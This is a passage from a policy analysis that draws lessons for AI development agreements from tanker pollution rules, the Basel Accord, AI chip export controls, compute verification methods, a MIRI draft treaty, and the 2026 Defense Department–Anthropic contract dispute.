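Suppose, with invented figures, that dumping saves a shipowner $2,000 in time and labour per voyage, and that one discharge in a thousand leads to a fine. The fine would have to exceed $2 million to make dumping unprofitable, and few courts would impose that much for a single discharge.

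An owner who wanted to avoid the equipment rule needed help from many more people. A shipyard had to build a tanker that broke the rules. A classification society, a private body that checks a ship's design and condition, had to approve it, and a government had to issue its pollution certificate. An insurer had to cover a ship without the right papers, and a customer had to trust it with a cargo. These businesses already dealt with one another. *Navigating a Risk-Filled Sea* (2020) lists owners, charterers, cargo owners, insurers, brokers, classification societies and surveyors among those with an interest in a ship's condition. Governments could therefore add one more requirement to a system of checks the industry already paid for.

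The last check came in port, where an inspector could usually confirm compliance by looking at a certificate, and could examine the ship itself if there were clear grounds for doubt. The port could also detain a ship that lacked the equipment, without waiting for the flag state to prosecute. Detention kept a ship from sailing even if its owner had registered it under a lenient flag or placed it in a separate company. Guillaume Vuillemey finds that shipping companies have increasingly done both, and that a main motive is to escape regulation and liability.

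Fitting a tanker with segregated tanks costs $5 million. If the tanker makes ten voyages a year for twenty years, the extra running costs add $300,000, for a total of $5.3 million before interest. An owner who left out the tanks would save that money. But if ports and customers refused a tanker that could earn $20,000 a day, the owner would lose the whole saving in 265 days and would still have a ship that was hard to sell.

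Mitchell attributes the result to four features of the equipment rule. It made violations easier to see, allowed strong, credible penalties, used existing inspections, and prevented violations instead of punishing them afterwards. All four changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Crude oil washing recovered valuable oil, so it might have spread even without a rule. Segregated tanks are better evidence because they cost owners money and brought no return.

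American power helped create the equipment rule. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell, 1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain, which had moderate influence and only a mild preference for stricter rules, to the United States, which had much more influence and a much stronger preference. Shipping countries accepted segregated tanks largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more. The United States also wrote the requirements into its own law in 1978, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave inspectors instructions for enforcing them. An owner who wanted to sell oil to Americans had to comply whatever happened to the treaty.

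Unlike segregated tanks, which work because of how the ship is built, the separators that clean oily water from a ship's engine room work only if the crew runs them. In 2022, American courts convicted several shipping companies over hidden discharges or false records. Blank Rome's *Oily Water Pollution Prosecutions Continue* describes a case in which a ship manager and a chief engineer admitted keeping false records about water that had bypassed the separator. The manager's plea agreement called for a $1.1 million fine.

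A promise to run no training above a certain size resembles the limit on oil discharges from tankers, because a developer can break it on any day, in private, and an inspector has to reconstruct what happened. A requirement to buy only chips with built-in monitoring, like those that Aarne and Petrie propose, resembles the rule on tanker equipment, because chip manufacturers, cloud providers, insurers and lenders could all refuse to deal with a developer that lacked them. The chip requirement has this advantage only if the developer's engineers cannot switch the monitoring off. Otherwise the monitoring is more like an oil separator, which a crew can leave off, than a segregated tank, which is built into the ship.

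### The Basel Accord and access to New York and London

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but usually raises its costs. In the early 1980s, several Latin American countries could not repay their debts to American banks, and in 1983 Congress told regulators to require more capital. American banks complained that this would help foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which held much less capital and were gaining share in international lending.

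Regulators from the leading economies had been discussing a common standard for bank capital for years without agreeing on one. In January 1987, the United States and Britain announced a joint standard and made clear that they might apply it to foreign banks doing business in their countries. New York and London were the most important centres of international finance, and a large bank could hardly compete without access to them. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries later that year. In 1988 the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors, published an accord for the main industrial countries that required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, adjusted for risk.

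The usual explanation is that regulators were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each wanted safer banks but feared that its own banks would lose business to foreign competitors if it raised standards alone. A common standard removed that fear, and the Anglo-American threat only sped up a bargain that benefited everyone.

*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians sought the 1988 Basel Accord to solve a domestic problem. Voters wanted stricter rules after the debt crisis, and banks wanted protection from the cost. An international standard satisfied both by making foreign banks bear some of that cost. Other governments agreed only after the United States used its financial power to remove the option of keeping existing rules.

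Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old arrangement was worth 10 to Japan, the common standard 7, and exclusion from New York and London 4. The accord would then be self-enforcing, but Japan would be worse off than before. Under the usual explanation, the common standard might instead be worth 12, and Japan would be better off, but an outside observer would see the same stable agreement.

The negotiations support parts of both accounts. The order of events fits Oatley and Nabors, because years of talks about shared benefits had failed and agreement followed within months of the threat. But Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, which made the standard much easier to meet while the Tokyo stock market was high. So the accord probably moved less of the cost to Japan than American banks had hoped. Lall (2014) describes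 intense battles over who would pay under later versions of the accord, involving large international banks, smaller regional lenders and banks from emerging markets.

Once the accord was in force, banks found ways to meet the standard without becoming much safer. The accord gave each type of asset a risk weight. Loans to companies counted in full, home mortgages at half, and loans to the governments of most rich countries at zero. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, $4 million for the same amount of mortgages, and none for loans to those governments.

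The weights were crude, and banks took advantage of that. A loan to a very secure company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, although the shaky one paid more interest. A bank could sell its safest loans and keep the riskiest, which raised its real risk without changing its official ratio. Promises to lend for up to one year had a weight of zero, so banks wrote many of them for 364 days. A revised accord in 2004 let large banks estimate many of their own weights with internal models, which gave them a new way to reduce the capital they needed. By 2008, some banks that met the international standard were close to collapse.

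Banks did this without having to lie. Developers could respond to a limit on training compute in the same way, by moving work into categories that the limit counts lightly or by splitting a large project into several that each fall below it. The risk is greatest if developers measure their own activity, as large banks came to calculate their own risk weights.

### Features that recur

| Agreement | What a defector stood to lose | What success depended on | How some actors got round it |
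|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Substitutes, and money for poorer members | Small plants made CFC-11 illegally |
| Kyoto Protocol | Credits and future allowances, but only if it stayed | Low costs for most members | Canada left |
| Tanker equipment | Insurance, customers and entry to ports | Equipment that others could see | Crews bypassed devices that they had to operate |
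| Tanker discharges | A small chance of a fine | Honest captains | Crews dumped oil at sea |
| Basel Accord | Business in New York and London | Two dominant markets | Banks chose assets with low risk weights |

Under the Montreal and Basel agreements and the tanker equipment rule, an actor that defected risked losing something it needed from other businesses or governments, and those who could withhold it lost little by doing so. A port that detained one tanker could still receive oil from others, and a member that stopped buying CFCs from outsiders could buy them from members. This partly addresses the doubt about whether members would carry out a threat to restrict trade, at least where they have other suppliers.

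The United States had also limited its own companies before each of these three agreements took full effect. That gave American companies a reason to want the same limits for foreign rivals, and it made the American threat to act alone believable. The Kyoto Protocol lacked this domestic support. In 1997, before negotiators finished the treaty, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. If this pattern holds, a domestic law could be a step towards an international agreement on AI. But three cases led by the same country are a small sample, and the United States may have chosen problems where its companies had little to lose.

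DuPont could replace CFCs with a product that earned it more money. A developer that gave up its most capable model might sell narrower or better-tested systems instead, but nobody has shown that these would earn as much. Without a profitable substitute, restraint would cost a developer far more than the phase-out cost DuPont, and payments to lagging companies or states would have to be correspondingly larger.

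The parallel with visible equipment is more promising, because data centres are large and few suppliers make advanced chips. Control over access to a dominant market can also bring in reluctant companies, and the European Union might use its market this way. But Japan's banks had no substitute for New York's market, whereas a large AI developer with a big home market, a friendly government and its own supply of chips could refuse the terms and keep growing, much as China and India could have done with CFCs before the London meeting.

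## Evidence from controls on AI chips

A buyer can ignore a supplier's conditions if it can get the same goods elsewhere. Very few buyers of advanced AI chips have that option, because several stages of production each depend on one to three companies.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its fast memory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count only three makers of that memory. Most AI chip designs come from Nvidia, and developers that don't own enough chips rent them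 from cloud companies.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all, between them |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | United States | The vast majority |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | About 60% in 2025, between them |

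A chip has to pass through every stage of manufacture, so the only supplier at any stage can stop production by refusing to sell. If a stage has three suppliers, as memory does, all three have to refuse. Nearly all the essential suppliers are under the authority of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or Japan, which is a major maker of chipmaking equipment. China is building a separate supply chain, but its factories have no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

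The concentration of chip supply reduces the incentive to defect much more for some actors than for others. A state with no chip industry gains little by staying outside an agreement if it would then get no new chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory cut off the United States from ASML's machines or TSMC's factories if it broke its promises, but they are unlikely to do so because both rely on it for their security.

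Export controls may still make American restraint easier by reducing the fear that a rival will catch up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic rules, at least in the short term. Denying chips to a rival would then raise S, the payoff for holding back alone. How much S rises depends on how far behind the controls keep the rival.

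### Whether the supplier states held together

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences, which it usually refused, to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan adopted similar limits on equipment in 2023. They did so partly under pressure, since the United States claims authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. The United States had used similar pressure to bring Japan's banks under the Basel Accord.

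The three governments controlled the newest machines more strictly than older ones. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. But Chinese chipmakers bought many of ASML's older machines, and China accounted for more than a third of the company's sales in 2024.

The United States made the sharpest reversals. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, adopted licensing terms the next month, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) recounts. Shipments to China and Macau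 were capped at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and eligible chips faced a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three unnamed people, reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

In November 2026 Washington tightened its policy again with a rule, announced by BIS (2026), meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. This limit equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on figures in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to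 chips already installed in a data centre. Citing the risk of diversion, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The American government seems to have been divided over this rule. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies.

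The allies kept to the controls on the most important chipmaking machines, while the US government, which had organised the coalition, changed its policy on chips several times in two years. Commercial pressure probably explains part of this. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China. If the supplier states had to enforce an AI agreement, the largest of them might be the hardest to hold to it.

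Refusing to sell costs a supplier much less when other customers are waiting. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that total revenue would not suffer because the company had a large enough backlog of orders. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but a shortage of chips makes a threat to withhold them more credible. The threat would become less credible if supply caught up with demand.

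China also controls a chokepoint, because it refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chips. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended an expansion of its own export controls in the same deal. China's ability to retaliate had therefore given the United States more to lose by restricting exports. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the November 2026 rule as well.

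### What China lost

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or between 5 and 6 per cent. Chinese companies may use more than this because they can rent chips abroad and because the count includes 3.36 million chips whose owners are either smaller companies or unknown.

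Smuggling closes part of the gap, but nobody knows how much. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a best guess of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, online offers and press reports.

Estimates of China's own production are also uncertain. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he was defending the controls, and some outside estimates were much higher. Huawei had also obtained processors made by TSMC through an intermediary, so some of its chips were evidence of a leak in the controls more than of Chinese manufacturing success.

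The controls have burdened Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Yet Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the American frontier. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months.

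The controls may have worked even though the lag is short, because without them there might have been no lag. Chinese developers could also catch up by learning from published research and the outputs of American models, neither of which requires many chips. They may be further behind in ways the lag doesn't measure, such as how many customers they can serve or experiments they can run at once. Chips also last for several years, so a country that loses access to new ones keeps much of its capacity at first. Overall, the controls seem to have reduced China's computing power substantially but given the United States only a short period in which it could safely slow down alone.

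Most leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The lag is therefore roughly how long the rest of the world waits for abilities that American companies reach first. Scher and colleagues expect that if China joined an agreement and stopped training larger models, the next competitor would need a couple of years to catch up.

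### Chips that China turned away

The H200 gave Beijing a chance to regain some of the access to American chips it had lost. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that Washington had widened its licences by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible. Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* (Republic World) reports that Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology.

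Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia stopped all shipments of licensed Hopper chips to China in November. Kress gave no reason. Beijing's import limits, the new American rule and Huang's departure as chief executive the week before could each have contributed, so the halt is weak evidence of which government's policy mattered more.

Beijing's refusal is more informative. The chips in Hong Kong amounted to more than half of all those that Epoch AI attributes to China, and Beijing held them back while Chinese companies were short of computing power. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, so the sacrifice was smaller than the number implies. Still, a buyer that has seen the same supplier stop, resume and again stop sales has good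 reason to pay more for chips whose supply nobody can cut off. Each purchase from Huawei also helps to build an alternative to Nvidia, which would weaken a later threat to withhold chips.

Export controls also differ from an agreement because China cannot end them by limiting its own AI development. The January 2026 licence terms covered American supply, revenue, security testing and the identity of buyers, but did not limit the size of the models buyers could train. The H200 episode therefore cannot show whether China would accept limits on AI in return for chips. Like a subsidy in the repeated game, access to chips supports restraint only if it depends on China's compliance.

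### What inspectors could see

A supplier can attach such a condition only if it can check how buyers use their chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that declared chips are being used as their owner claims and that no large group of undeclared chips exists.

The simplest way to check declared chips is to visit them. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, register their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could start doing this immediately if they agreed to give access.

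A chip could also prove its location by answering messages from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Its owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. But anyone who extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies can answer from somewhere else.

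A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. One way to check is to account for its time. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its owner declares how it used them, and inspectors confirm 700,000, or 97 per cent, by rerunning samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. If each chip runs at half its maximum speed, the other 20,000 chip-hours are still enough for a training run about a quarter of the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020.

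Another method makes large training runs impractical. Training one model on many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions in text does. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, for example, 128, but only slowly with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code.

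States would still worry about what inspectors might learn. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which a data centre issues short codes, called cryptographic commitments, that fix a record of its data without revealing it. The owner later supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. Programs there confirm that the data matches the codes, check it against the rules and release only the result. If the scheme worked, it would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

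Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues expect that new features inside chips, such as those needed for Aarne and Petrie's proposed guarantees, will take several years to spread, while separate devices attached to the network might be ready in months. Baker and colleagues warn that owners could probably get around both kinds of hardware until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage are available sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

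Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could find more. How much more they could find depends mainly on the size of the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later edition of Scher and Thiergart's report, puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts.

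| H100s in a hidden cluster | Approximate power | Time for a run of 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 4 months | Low |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Very low |

The times assume that each chip runs at half its maximum speed and that larger clusters lose no efficiency. The chances in the first four rows are based on Scher and colleagues' judgement. A run of 10²⁴ operations is smaller than those behind today's leading models. If an agreement banned only much larger runs, a violator would need a cluster that inspectors could probably see. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 H100s more than three years. But a violator could divide the work between several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could train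 a large model together.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as clusters get smaller, the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Tracking every new chip from the factory helps much more than satellites, because it limits the problem to chips that owners hid before the agreement began. Those chips would also wear out within several years. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out consumer graphics chips, some of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

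### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, drafted an agreement that combines most of these methods. It would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

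The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about four times that amount. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies could keep owning their chips and running existing models, but inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The American threshold for remote access is much looser, and a cluster at that threshold could complete a run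 of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days.

Members could buy tracked AI chips with a presumption of approval, while sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. Similarly, nuclear exporters supply reactors only to states that accept inspections. Even members would face stricter limits on chipmaking equipment, because a state could join, build its own factories and then leave.

### Why the draft does not need every state to join

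Scher and colleagues reason that the United States and China lead AI development and have enough influence to attract nearly all other states. Under the draft, members would receive security and access to chips, while outsiders would face export controls and sanctions. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project. The coalition therefore needs every capable state either to comply or to lack the means to defect, which is a weaker requirement than universal membership.

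The record of export controls gives this claim some support. China kept up with the American frontier because it had a large chip industry, many engineers and a huge domestic market. Few other states have similar advantages, and under the draft China would help enforce the controls. The controls would probably work much better against the remaining outsiders than they have against China.

But the United States and China don't control the supply chain alone, so they would need the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan to cooperate. Taiwan is the most delicate case, because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

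Control of the chip supply also gives the two leading governments little reason to coordinate with each other. Scher and colleagues assume that both governments have come to fear superintelligence enough to want a halt, and they acknowledge that neither did in mid-2025. In effect, they start from a trust dilemma and design the verification it requires. If either government still preferred to race against a restrained rival, denying chips to third countries would not change that preference.

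Either leader could also break out openly, since the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues concede that this might leave others little time to respond. In Gan's model, that time gets shorter if compute keeps growing during a pause. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting its governing council cap chip production. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, continue development until AI matched top human experts in 2035, and then pause until 2040. This would require less sacrifice at first, but each side would have far more powerful systems to misuse if the pause failed.

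The council would begin with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act. Since the council approves special inspections of suspected violations, a suspect could apparently block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could use its veto under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft relies on each side's intelligence services to reduce this risk. They could detect a violation but might not be able to prove it to other members.

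Other drawbacks are easier to foresee. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and could help governments monitor and control their citizens. They describe many of their numbers as guesses. A cap on training also leaves existing models in use. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025, and many of these could not be recalled because developers had published their weights.

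### When training needs fewer chips

Better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about a week, in a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitoring system. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

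The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Larger approved training runs could use only techniques on an official list. Scher and colleagues argue that governments could monitor the ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to monitor such a ban, including methods for detecting secret projects and monitoring organisations that do high-risk research. It ranks the methods by informally assessing their costs and benefits, and no government has tested them together.

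Research bans lack most of the advantages of chip controls. A new method may fit on a few pages and can spread in a conversation, so governments have no equivalent of Taiwan's chip factories to control. Some of the research that makes models safer may also make them more capable, so inspectors would have to judge researchers' purposes as well as their actions. If AI systems could do much of the research, inspectors would need to monitor how people used existing models as well as watch a limited number of experts.

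Governments could respond by lowering the compute limit each year, but they would have to find ever smaller clusters. They could instead start with a very low limit, as the draft does, and give up more of AI's usefulness from the beginning. Delay makes both choices harder. If the trend continued for five years after the draft appeared, a limit allowing the same level of ability in 2030 would have to be about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which 16 H100s could complete in three days.

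## Evidence from government purchasing

Governments can influence AI developers as customers as well as through the supply of chips, and a customer needs no treaty to set terms.

### How purchasing terms work

Suppose a government announces that it will buy only AI models that outsiders have tested for six weeks. Each developer then compares the value of the contract with the cost of complying. In an invented example, the contract would earn a developer called Alder a profit of 30 before that cost. Testing every model would cost 25, mostly through delayed sales to other customers, and leave a profit of 5. Testing only a separate government version would cost 10, plus the extra cost of maintaining two versions. If that extra cost is 5, Alder makes 15 from the separate version, and its other customers still get untested models. If it is 18, the separate version leaves only 2, so Alder tests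 every model.

Government purchasing terms spread to the rest of the market when it is expensive to make a separate version for the government. They can also spread if government orders pay for skills and equipment that later make testing cheaper for everyone. A limit on training would have to apply to the whole company. Otherwise, a developer could sell the government a small model and train a much larger one for its other customers.

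### Green buildings, computers and airbags

The most careful evidence comes from construction. *Government green procurement spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private green building standard. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that LEED spread nearly twice as fast among private developers in these cities as in similar cities without such a policy. This happened even where the policy set no rules or incentives for private developers.

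Cities that adopt green policies may have residents who want green buildings anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched each of these cities with others of similar size, demographics and environmental preferences, and followed cities over time. They also used instrumental variables to look for variation caused by something other than local demand. Private adoption of green building rose in neighbouring cities too, which suggests that architects and builders had gained expertise they could use elsewhere. But enthusiasm for green building could also have spread through a region for other reasons.

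Two federal purchases are harder to assess. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a voluntary standard that required idle machines to drop to 30 watts or less. The federal government was the world's largest buyer of computers, and within several years most new models met the standard. But Energy Star had started in 1992, and several large manufacturers had joined before the order. Laptop makers had also developed ways to save power to extend battery life. The order covered all federal agencies at once, which left no similar group of buyers for comparison.

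In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags, equal to roughly one in 2,000 of the cars Americans bought in 1985. The order gave Ford a guaranteed first customer and a chance to see how airbags performed on the road. But in 1984 regulators had already told manufacturers to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts, so Ford had another reason to develop airbags. The purchase may have helped airbags spread faster, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the regulation.

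In all three cases, governments asked for a feature that suppliers could add at moderate cost and that other customers might also want. Safety testing could fit this pattern, but slower development fits it less well because most customers want better models sooner.

### Federal rules for buying AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda setting general rules for federal AI. AI counts as "high-impact" if it strongly influences decisions about matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and have people oversee it. Suppliers may not train commercial models on agencies' non-public data without permission. An executive order in July 2025 also required language models sold to agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. None of these rules limits how large a model developers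 may train or how quickly they may release it.

Defence contracts add security checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's 18 months of vetting for a top secret clearance. The Department of Defense and outside cloud providers also test each new version of Anthropic's model, Claude, before the department uses it. Government buyers can already make outside testing a condition of sale, though these tests mainly check whether a model suits their own work.

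On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In March the GSA proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts. Suppliers that accept such a clause give up their own limits on how their AI is used.

### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

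That autumn, during talks about a wider deployment, the department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was written without AI's capabilities in mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier.

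On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

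Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei told his staff that the agreed safeguards were "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

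Two courts then reached different results under the two laws:

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

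In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the department's chief negotiator had written to Amodei that "we are very close here". She left the department free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute in her case. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intent. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

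The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expected the court to grant the request because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

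### Whether the department increased the pressure to defect

Anthropic's limits were its own policy, so dropping them would not have broken an agreement with other developers. But the dispute suggests how a shared limit might fare. Suppose Alder and Birch had promised each other not to supply autonomous weapons. The department's terms would raise T, because the first company to break the promise would win the contract, and lower S, because the company that kept the promise could lose other business as well. The department's leverage, however, depends on having another supplier. If both companies refused, it would have to accept the limit, do without their models or try to compel one of them.

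OpenAI's deal seems to fit this reasoning, but it is weak evidence of defection because OpenAI had no agreement with Anthropic and claimed to have kept similar limits. Anthropic's refusal also shows that the pressure was not strong enough to change every developer's policy.

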